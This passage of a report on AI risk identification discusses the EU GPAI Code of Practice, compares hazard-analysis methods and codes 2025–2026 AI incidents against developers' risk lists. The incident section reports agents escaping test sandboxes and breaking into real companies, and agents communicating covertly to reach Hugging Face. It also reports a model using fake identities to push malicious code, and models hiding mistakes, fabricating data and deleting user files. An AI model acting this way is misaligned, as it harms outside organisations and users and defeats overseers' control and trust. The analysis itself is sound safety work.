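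The candidate risk should easily qualify for the first list because it is already known. Public mental health is among the examples in Appendix 1.1, and OpenAI has already promised to test its models for emotional reliance.

The provider might instead argue that the dependence comes from the product rather than the model. The assistant's personality, memory and notifications are features of an AI system, and the chapter applies to providers of models. A recital on contextual assessment partly addresses this argument. Under the recital, the chapter does not cover AI systems, but the assessment should include, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing power available when the model runs. A provider that runs the assistant itself can foresee all of these. It has a stronger case for not foreseeing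 a companion app that another firm launches a year later, although it knows that it sells to such firms.

The company then compares the candidate with the nine characteristics in Appendix 1.2. Three are essential because they come from the legal definition, and the other six only contribute to the judgement. Both sides of the argument are easy to write:

| Characteristic | Reason to keep emotional dependence | Reason to drop it |
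|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities (essential) | Long memory and a natural voice may deepen attachment | People also grow attached to much simpler chatbots |
| Significant impact on the EU market (essential) | It could harm tens of thousands of people | Nobody has a reliable count |
| Spreads across the value chain (essential) | Companion apps inherit the model's manner | App makers choose the personality |
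| Grows with capability | Better models may hold attention for longer | Better models may also notice distress sooner |
| Grows with reach | More users mean more cases | Little to say |
| Develops quickly | One update changes the model for everyone | Dependence usually takes weeks or months |
| Sets off other risks | Dependent users may be easier to manipulate | The link is speculative |
| Hard to reverse | Withdrawing a companion can itself cause distress | The company can undo a bad update |
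| A few actors cause wide harm | A small product team can affect millions | The harm happens in separate conversations |

The second row depends on numbers that the company would have to estimate. If one user in a thousand became seriously dependent, that would be 40,000 people. At one in 100,000, it would be 400, and the company could more plausibly call the impact insignificant.

The first row gives the company its strongest argument for excluding dependence. People confided in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, so dependence is not unique to advanced models. But if "specific" meant "impossible without an advanced model", much of the compulsory list would fail too, since people were manipulating voters and hacking power grids long before these models existed. A more sensible reading is that the most capable models must make the risk substantially worse. The Code does not settle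 which reading is correct. Its only guidance is that, where there is doubt, signatories should interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition.

At the third step, the company decides which candidates are systemic risks. Measure 2.1 does not specify how many of the six contributing characteristics are enough, or how much evidence the company needs before it drops a candidate, so a reluctant team could follow the same steps as a diligent one and reach the opposite conclusion.

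The AI Office might not notice the difference. Before release, a signatory must send the Office a Model Report that describes how it searched for risks and justifies its account of the risks it found. No measure expressly requires the signatory to list the candidate risks it rejected. The signatory must keep a record of "key decisions" in its risk assessment and provide that record if the Office asks, but the Office would have to know what to ask for.

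A company has less work to do if it drops a candidate systemic risk. For every risk it keeps, it must run state-of-the-art tests, model how the harm could happen, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and monitor the risk after release. It may go ahead with the model only if it judges each of these risks acceptable.

The Code makes one of these duties lighter for risks outside the compulsory four. For the four, a provider must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For instance, a provider could accept the risk if heavy users of the assistant do not become lonelier than lighter users in a controlled trial. OpenAI, by contrast, leaves a risk off its tracked list under its own criteria if it cannot measure the risk well.

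If the developer kept the candidate risk, Measure 2.2 would call for a scenario like the following. A man whose wife has recently died talks to a companion app every evening. After the developer updates the model, it becomes more affectionate and starts to discourage him from ending conversations. He stops answering his daughter's calls. The app's maker sees only that he is using the product more, and counts the update as a success. This scenario gives the developer something it could test, namely how the model responds when a lonely user says goodnight. It also shows that feedback is missing, because neither the developer nor the app's maker learns how the man is doing.

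Part of the scenario might fall under harmful manipulation if someone had designed the app to keep grieving people subscribed. The definition covers persuasion through long conversations and personalised targeting. But it requires "strategic" distortion, and the app's affection could be an accidental result of training on users' approval.

### How close the search comes to hazard analysis

The Code goes further than most company policies by making the search compulsory and dividing it into steps. The provider must also repeat the search before release, after certain major changes or incidents, and normally every six months for its most capable models on the market. Appendix 1.3 resembles the guidewords in a HAZOP because it lists things a team might otherwise forget, such as interactions with other AI systems.

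A company could fairly easily turn the appendices into a systematic method by combining each of the 37 sources with each of the five types of risk and asking what harm could result. Answering all 185 questions would take about 15 hours at five minutes each. Combining "number of end-users" with "public health" would lead fairly directly to emotional dependence, while combining "lack of performance reliability" with "safety" might lead to a model that blacks out a power grid by mistake.

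Measure 2.1 does not require this, however. A provider could meet its wording with an STPA, a two-day workshop, or perhaps a meeting where specialists read the appendices and discuss their concerns. The Code calls for "at least state-of-the-art" methods for testing models, modelling risks and estimating the size of those risks, but does not repeat the phrase in the measure on identification. A strict regulator could still interpret the measure as requiring such methods, because signatories must have a state-of-the-art framework overall and, according to a recital, appropriate measures will often need to meet that standard.

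The search also has no fixed description of the system to work through. An engineer doing an FMEA can tell when the analysis has covered every part on the parts list. A provider using the Code has no similar way to tell when it has searched enough, and a reviewer has no such list to check the results against. The provider does have to describe how people use the model and how it expects them to use it, but that description is part of the Model Report, not the search.

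Another reporting duty is closer to engineering practice. The Model Report must explain the provider's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. A supplier of car parts records similar assumptions about how its parts will be used, but it gives them to the carmaker, who checks them. The Model Report goes to the AI Office, and a hospital that builds on the model may see only a published summary, from which the provider can remove commercially sensitive details.

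### The dispute over the compulsory list

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: versions of the present four, plus large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. Automated research later became part of loss of control, whose definition now mentions models that create or improve other AI. The third draft, in March 2025, took discrimination off the compulsory list and put risks to fundamental rights in a separate list for providers to consider.

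Civil society groups complained that this sidelined fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process, saying the Code failed to protect people's access to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act told the Commission it was dangerous and undemocratic to narrow the law through a voluntary code. They had a good textual argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights alongside public health and safety, and its recital on systemic risks mentions harmful bias and discrimination as well as weapons and cyber attacks.

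Much of industry thought the Code demanded too much. Meta refused to sign the final version in July 2025, arguing that it went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the compulsory list short. If every provider assesses the same four risks, the AI Office can compare their work, and no company gains by leaving out an expensive one. Each listed risk also needs measurable tiers, which are easier to define for hacking than for discrimination. Discrimination often depends on the application, so the maker of a recruitment tool may be better placed to find it than the maker of the model. Other European laws on data protection, equality and high-risk AI systems already deal with part of the problem.

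The argument about applications has a weakness. Suppose 500 employers screen job applicants with 500 different programs, each with its own faults. If one program wrongly rejects someone, that person can try another employer. But if all 500 programs run on the same model, they may reject the same person for the same reason, and no single recruitment company will see the pattern. The model's provider is better placed to find such a fault, which spreads across the value chain as the Act describes.

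The final Code was a compromise. It left discrimination off the compulsory list, but providers must now search all five broad types of risk and can no longer treat some as optional. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination but can still decide that it is not systemic. The protection this gives depends on how seriously companies carry out the open search.

### Practice up to December 2026

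By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that opts out of a chapter loses the easier route to showing compliance with that part of the law. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list, but the Act still applies to companies that have not signed if they offer general-purpose AI models in the EU.

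The companies' public documents contain little evidence of the open search. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported OpenAI's account of how its work fits the Code, but neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy describes a method for finding new candidate risks. Google DeepMind's four domains largely overlap with the Code's compulsory list. The companies' Model Reports to the AI Office may contain longer lists, but an outsider cannot tell whether a company considered emotional dependence and rejected it or never discussed it under the Code.

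The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office explained at the 17 July 2026 meeting how companies could use data on what people do with a model to monitor it and assess systemic risks. This advice is useful for the open search because dependence would show up in patterns of use long before it showed up in a laboratory test. The Office also told signatories to reserve "marginal-risk" clauses for exceptional circumstances. These clauses let a company go ahead with more capable models because a competitor may be releasing unsafe ones.

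The European Commission has published more detailed guidance on who should be responsible for risks than on how to find them. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on responsibilities, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. A similar checklist for Measure 2.1 could settle how companies should weigh the characteristics in Appendix 1.2 and what they should record about candidate risks they reject.

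The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions on their duties under Article 55.

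The Commission made more pointed requests after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessments as a result. The scientific panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These requests concern loss of control, which is already on the compulsory list. They test whether companies learn from incidents but reveal little about how companies search for other risks.

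Limited staff may explain part of this focus. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In a November open letter, a group of civil society organisations, politicians and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

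More staff alone would not solve the problem of unexplained choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers still partly define safety by their own criteria, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these criteria are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. For Measure 2.1, the taxonomy might list each candidate risk a provider dropped and the characteristic the provider thought it lacked.

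The AI Office could also influence which risks providers consider without rewriting the Code. The scientific panel has begun to plan work on "socio-technical risks" and manipulation, and Uuk reports that members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for advice. If the Office told providers that dependence on AI companions deserved attention, they would have to take this into account when compiling their lists of risks, though they could still conclude that the risk was not systemic.

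## Comparing how many hazards the methods find

The EU's Code lets providers choose how they search for risks. That choice matters only if some methods find important hazards that others miss. Safety engineers have occasionally tested whether they do by applying two methods to the same system, mostly in cars, aircraft and chemical plants.

### Two analysts and one braking system

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) studied a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, who had not looked at those results, applied FMEA to the same documents. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that they had taken about the same time.

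STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Each method found some that the other missed. For example, only the FMEA included an attacker who imitates one of the car's sensors. STPA described causes more fully, such as delayed or corrupted signals, while FMEA ranked its findings. The types of hazard did not clearly differ, although advocates of STPA had claimed that FMEA could not find software errors.

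These researchers invented neither method. They point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods like FMEA, and those comparisons mostly favoured STPA. In one, on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found every cause that fault trees had identified, plus others. In another, on a procedure for changing altitude over oceans, it produced 19 safety requirements missing from the official analyses. *A system safety approach for tomographic* (2019) also reports that STPA found more causal scenarios than FMEA for a radiotherapy system. These results may well reflect real advantages of STPA, but people who have spent years on a method probably apply it more skilfully than its rival.

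The braking study used only one analyst for each method, so we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, and the STPA analyst had five years in research. Two people both using FMEA might have disagreed as much as these two did.

### Three ways to count the same results

Sulaman and colleagues report 13 shared hazards, nine that only STPA found and eight that only FMEA found. In their row-by-row comparison, however, two STPA hazards each match a pair of FMEA hazards. If each pair counts as one, the methods share 11 hazards, and only STPA found another 11.

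The total also depends on how finely the analyst divides the hazards. Three of the STPA entries describe the car braking when it should not, with a different faulty signal each time. Three more describe the engine failing to reduce its torque. Merging each group changes which method has the longer list:

| Way of counting | STPA total | FMEA total | Shared | STPA only | FMEA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
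| The paper's summary | 22 | 21 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Merge FMEA hazards that match the same STPA hazard | 22 | 19 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Also merge STPA hazards with the same outcome | 18 | 19 | 11 | 7 | 8 |

Merging the FMEA hazards by outcome might reverse the order again. A lead of one or two hazards therefore means very little.

Counting hazards also weights them equally. The STPA analyst rated three of the 22 hazards as negligible, yet each adds as much to the total as a crash. A method will score high on this measure if it encourages people to write down trivial problems or lists several routes to the same accident.

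The most basic difficulty is that nobody knows how many hazards exist. The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate. In the second row of the table, FMEA found 11 of STPA's 22 hazards. If FMEA also found half of all hazards, its list of 19 implies a total of about 38. The two lists together contain 30, so both analysts missed about eight. This estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. But both analysts will notice the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large, so the true number of missed hazards is probably higher.

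A systematic method also offers more than a longer list of hazards. Taylor argues in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a report from Denmark's Risø laboratory, that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. Mylius argues for STPA largely because it gives analysts this knowledge, which a count of hazards does not measure.

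### Accidents in Finnish process plants

Hazard identification methods can be compared against real accidents instead of a list of hazards written by an analyst. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then judged which contributing factors each of the four methods, which included HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant.

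Their overall figure was 55%. It was 66% for physical causes, 49% for human causes and 33% for those involving management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' mistaken beliefs about the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

These figures come from judgements about what the methods would have found, not from analyses done before the accidents. Causes tend to look more foreseeable in hindsight, so even 55% may be too high. The low score for management and information causes matters for AI companies because an alert left unread over a weekend would be one such cause. The study did not include STPA, so it cannot show whether that method does better.

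Another way to test a method is to see whether independent teams reach the same answer. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (Suokas, 1985) tested HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks this way. The analyses produced a lot of useful information for preventing accidents but also had obvious omissions. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the way both methods search, which is closer to following rules of thumb than an algorithm. Two teams using the same guidewords can therefore find different causes.

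Comparing methods therefore requires a baseline for how much teams using the same method agree. If two HAZOP teams typically share 60% of their hazards, a 60% overlap between a HAZOP and an STPA does not show that the methods differ.

### Safety work that reassures without testing

An analysis can also make people more confident without making the system safer. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

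For instance, a company might hold twenty HAZOP meetings about its chat assistant after it has fixed the release date. The team fills in hundreds of worksheet rows, recommends nothing that would delay the release, and reports that the analysis is complete. The managers feel safer, although no finding could have changed their decision. The same criticism applies to a threat-modelling workshop that only confirms the domains a company already tracks.

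Analysts' confidence is also a poor guide to how complete their analysis is. In the braking study, the STPA analyst was confident of having found an "almost complete set of potential hazards", but the FMEA included eight hazards that were not in it. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017), Rae and Alexander question whether people should trust expert estimates of how likely an event is. Threat models for AI often use experts, combine several opinions and follow a formal procedure, all of which make people more confident in a safety analysis whether or not its estimates are accurate.

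One response is to examine how a team worked rather than what it found. *The quality assessment of safety analysis* develops a checklist for this and tests it by having several assessors judge the same analysis independently. An assessor using a checklist could notice that a HAZOP team had no pharmacist, but a team can follow every step and still miss an important hazard.

### What machine-learning practitioners thought

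People also have to be willing to use a method. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA for about five minutes each, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, then discussed each for about ten minutes.

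The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would add useful structure to their work, which relied on literature reviews, brainstorming and tests that engineers designed from scratch for each project. They could easily name ways a system might fail, but doubted they could name them all. Several wanted to start earlier in development, when a design is easier to change.

Some of them also questioned how either method would work for a system with many uses or no defined one, such as a large language model. One researcher said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of the whole system, which both methods need. Another said that they might not know whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely, which would make FMEA's scores hard to fill in. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type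 of person. Product teams are rewarded for launching products, so an analysis that delays a launch works against their interests.

STPA seemed harder to adopt than FMEA because many of the practitioners already knew processes like FMEA. They wanted concrete evidence of what STPA could deliver before investing in it. None of the practitioners had safety engineering expertise or tried either method on a real project for the study, so the interviews show what might help or hinder adoption but not whether the methods find more hazards.

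### Hazard analysis by language models

Language models could remove much of the work of hazard analysis. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. At two minutes a row, an engineer would need almost seven hours to check them. Liang and Sin had experts assess the output, partly because few industrial HAZOPs are available to compare it with.

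Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, did have a reference, a worksheet that experts had prepared. They gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared the results with this worksheet. All four models scored above 86% for similarity, yet only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. A row can closely resemble the expert's and still be wrong, for example if it lists falling pressure where the pressure would rise. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, and the other measures they suggested varied little.

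Tests of language models on STPA have also had mixed results. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in analyses by both ChatGPT and Gemini. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reviews earlier tests, including one in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 identified.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes software intended to make such analyses more dependable. For every command, the software creates a space for each of STPA's four questions, and the model must fill it by either describing an unsafe case or explaining why none applies. This stops the model from skipping questions, though its answers can still be poor.

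They ran five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The average number of unsafe commands identified per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. Four of the models were rerun with different random seeds and mostly gave similar totals each time. The choice of model can therefore change the total fourfold even when each model's results are consistent, and the totals do not show which of the problems are real.

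The tool is called "self-validating" because it also analyses itself. Tetteh and colleagues used an STPA of AI safety tools to derive eight rules for running these tools, such as recording every call to the model. They then checked whether models analysing their own tool would raise the same concerns. A strong pair of models covered all eight, and a weaker pair covered three. Padding the tool's description from 227 words to 490, without adding any components, raised the weaker pair's score to eight. The researchers also report that stricter instructions had seemed to improve coverage in an earlier test, but that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test under more controlled conditions.

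In a separate test, the researchers gave the models 20 prompts that invited bad practice, such as inventing a safety standard. Adding 21 rules about good analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. This is good evidence that instructions can improve how a model conducts an analysis, but the test did not measure whether the models found more real hazards. Throughout, the researchers judged results by their own scoring rules and keyword searches, and no practising safety engineers scored the same work. Tetteh and colleagues warn that the tool can still miss hazards specific to a field or misjudge their severity.

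Their work also shows that comparing lists automatically is hard. An early version matched items by their labels and reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controller. Its replacement compares words, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning.

Many of these tests used models such as GPT-4o, from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. Even a better model could narrow the range of hazards its users consider. Siddique argues that engineers who read an AI's list first will mostly check what is on it rather than look for what is missing. The estimate that checking takes up 60–70% of their effort is Siddique's own, and the paper's mathematical results are theory rather than measurement. But the concern is plausible enough to justify an easy precaution. The pharmacist and engineer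 reviewing the dose assistant could write their own lists before they see the model's draft.

### A fair test on a frontier model

None of these studies compares threat modelling with a systematic method on a frontier model. Mylius's demonstration comes closest, but it used only STPA.

A developer could run the missing experiment on its own chat assistant. It would recruit teams of three, each with an AI engineer, a safety engineer and a specialist in biology or cyber security, and assign them at random to threat modelling or STPA. Every team would get the same training time, system description and access to staff, and 40 hours for the analysis. A third group of teams could list hazards without a set method, to show whether either method is better than unstructured discussion for the same length of time.

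Before the teams start, the organisers would plant perhaps 20 faults in a test copy of the system, with supporters of each method choosing half. One fault might be an alert that goes to an employee who has left, and another might be a filter that an attacker can defeat by spreading a request over several conversations. The total number of planted hazards would be known, whereas the braking study had no such known total.

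Someone would then rewrite all the findings in the same format, so that assessors could merge duplicates and rate severity without knowing which method produced each finding. The main results would be the share of serious hazards each method found and how much teams using the same method agreed. The developer could also seal the lists and compare them with the following year's incidents.

The number of teams needed depends on how much their totals vary. If the totals for teams using the same method have a standard deviation of eight serious hazards, the developer would need about 16 teams per method to have a good chance of detecting an average difference of eight between the methods. With three people per team, each working 40 hours, the trial would take 3,840 hours, or roughly two years of one person's time. A trial with five or six teams per method would take about a third as many hours,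 but the difference would have to be about twice as large for the trial to detect it reliably.

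## Checking developers' risk lists against incidents and outside reviews

A trial like that would take months to organise, but a reviewer can already compare developers' risk lists with the incidents that followed. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, all acknowledged that models had acted against real organisations during tests. Some harms of this kind were missing from the developers' lists, while others were listed but happened in a way the developer had not foreseen.

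### How to code an incident

Coding means sorting incidents into fixed categories. A reviewer could do it in five steps:

1. Decide which period and sources to cover, and what counts as an incident, before reading any reports.
2. Merge reports of the same event.
3. Record the harm, its causes and where it happened, such as in a public product or at an outside tester.
4. Find the framework that the developer had in force on that date.
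5. Compare the two and record a result.

Each incident falls into one of four categories. It is "anticipated" if the framework listed the domain and the developer had a threat model for that path to harm. It is an "unexpected path" if the framework listed the domain but the developer had not foreseen how the harm would occur. It is "excluded" if the developer knew of the risk and chose to leave it out. It is a "missing domain" if nothing on the list covers the harm and the developer seems not to have considered it.

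A developer has reason to lengthen its list when an incident or outside review reveals a missing risk domain. An unexpected path to harm within a listed domain suggests instead that the developer needs to examine more closely how its systems, staff and suppliers interact, which methods such as STPA are intended to do.

The date used in the fourth step can change the result. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list in September. An incident of mass manipulation in June 2025 would have fallen outside both lists, although each list covered it at some point that year.

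Almost any incident looks unexpected if the reviewer describes it in enough detail. Reviewers can address this by describing every path in one sentence that gives only the actor, the setting and the harm, such as "agents in an internal test break into another company".

Two people should code each incident separately, because some of these judgements are close. Suppose they agree on 30 of 40 incidents, or 75%, and each puts 70% of the incidents under unexpected path, 20% under missing domain and 10% under excluded. If they had assigned results at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54%. The agreement beyond chance is (0.75 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. At that score, the reviewers should publish the disputed cases along with the totals.

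### Six cases from 2025 and 2026

Several of the 2026 incidents began with one supplier, Irregular, which runs hacking exercises for AI developers. It meant to keep the exercises offline but left them connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the exercise's fictional target. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May and stopped once it had identified them as real. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular considers the breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a single issue. Counting them as four separate surprises would exaggerate how often developers are surprised.

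Anthropic's models were involved in four such incidents, all in exercises from one outside partner. The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. Anthropic (2026) later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers replayed part of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. Reviewers should therefore expect to revise the causes they record from a company's first announcement.

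OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a separate incident inside OpenAI, in which agents were supposed to take a hacking test offline and mostly alone. Instead, they found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers. Impossible tasks may have contributed to the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages.

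UK AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access to let them download tools, so the test involved no escape. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so the test could count as one incident, ten or 19.

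In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models hid mistakes, invented missing data, searched for credentials they had no permission to use and put files on public websites.

Software developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases during ordinary use, though the evidence for this case is thinner. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The sixth case, described earlier, is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

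| Case | Harm | Main causes | Nearest domain on the developer's list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, OpenAI, 2025 | Encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | No test for flattery | None | Missing domain |
| Irregular's tests, four developers, 2026 | Break-ins at real organisations | Open connection, reckless models | Cyber security or misalignment | Unexpected path |
| Hugging Face, OpenAI, July 2026 | Break-in and access to some private data | Agents working together, missing monitors, warnings that did not reach managers | Cyber security | Unexpected path |
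| UK AISI's test, mostly Anthropic, July 2026 | Attempted attack on public software | Persistent model, open internet, weak monitoring | Sabotage by misaligned models | Unexpected path, but disputable |
| Six disclosures, OpenAI, September 2026 | False data, files made public | Models taking shortcuts | Loss of control, under the EU Code | Disputable |
| Deleted files, OpenAI, July 2026 | Lost work | Agent exceeding its permissions | None at this severity | Excluded |

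Two of the results depend on how broadly the reviewer interprets a domain. Anthropic's first Risk Report under its current policy covered sabotage by misaligned models. A model that attacks strangers to finish its assigned task is misaligned, but "sabotage" usually suggests a hidden aim, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in its own four incidents. A strict reader could therefore say that no domain in the report covers the UK AISI case. OpenAI's six disclosures are even harder to classify, because inventing data is very different from humans losing control of a model, though the habit that produces it could matter a great deal in a more capable system.

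OpenAI tracks the cyber domain, and the harm at Hugging Face was clearly a cyber attack. But threat models for cyber attacks normally start with a criminal or a hostile state, and nobody intended this attack. UK AISI also concluded from its own test that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authority in a research setting, as well as from people who misuse a public model.

None of the six cases counts as anticipated, but much of this result comes from how the cases were selected. When a developer foresees a path to harm and blocks it, there is usually no incident to report. The cases are also ones that companies or journalists documented well, so the proportions in the table are not estimates of how often each result occurs.

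### Would a system-level analysis have helped?

The 2026 break-ins support the critics' case for analysing whole systems more strongly than the case for longer risk lists. Adding another domain to OpenAI's framework would not have changed what its managers knew in July. In late May, a team at the company had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Engineers repaired the affected service, which also erased the messages. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

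Analysts applying STPA to the testing programme would have listed "restart the tests" as a command and asked when giving it would be unsafe. One obvious answer is before anybody understands how the agents got online. The analysts would also have asked what information reaches the person giving the command. OpenAI already had software that scans models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

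UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This fits STPA's idea of a controller with an out-of-date picture of the system it controls. Rismani and colleagues added this type of scenario to STPA for systems whose abilities change.

A source told Sabin that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations of how the tests would run. The airline and the assistant's supplier had the same problem in the earlier example.

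All of this is easier to see in hindsight. Nobody is known to have carried out an STPA of these tests in advance, and one might have missed the agents' messages, because a control structure shows only the channels that designers know about and the agents created a new one. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. If so, a security checklist might have worked as well as a hazard analysis.

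A system-level analysis would also not have shown how the models were likely to behave. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A developer needs tests like these to know how much it must rely on its other safeguards. UK AISI found that misconfigured instructions had made some of its tasks seem impossible, but that agents also broke the rules when the instructions were correct.

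### What incident databases leave out

Public incident databases offer many more cases, but their quality is uneven. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini 3.5* page lists an outage that a software developer attributes to a coding agent, which reportedly also fabricated records of the recovery. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, relies on news articles and labels its summaries as AI-generated. The OECD's *Google's Gemini Spark Leak Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026) concerns a leaked product plan and states that no harm had occurred. Counting entries would give the leaked plan the same weight as the outage.

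Incident databases can show that a path to harm exists. One credible report of an agent destroying a company's records is enough reason to add that path to a hazard log. But databases are poor at showing how common a harm is or which company has more of it. If one company discloses eight of its 10 incidents and another discloses eight of its 40, the database would show the same number for both.

The companies differed widely in how quickly they disclosed incidents. Irregular notified them in late July, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts within days. Google confirmed its three incidents on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. During those seven weeks, a reviewer using public sources would have recorded no incidents for Google.

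OpenAI was slow to disclose another case, in which its agents wrote thousands of posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The public learned of it from outside researchers in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company had treated the episode as similar to misalignment it had already described, and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known of it for weeks.

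The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. A company that never ran such a search could find fewer incidents even if its practices were worse.

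OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days to publish straightforward cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including many that involve other companies, can take longer. Any employee can nominate a case and appeal to senior leaders if overruled. This should make OpenAI's record more complete, but the policy is voluntary. If competitors do not adopt something similar, OpenAI may look less safe simply because it reports more.

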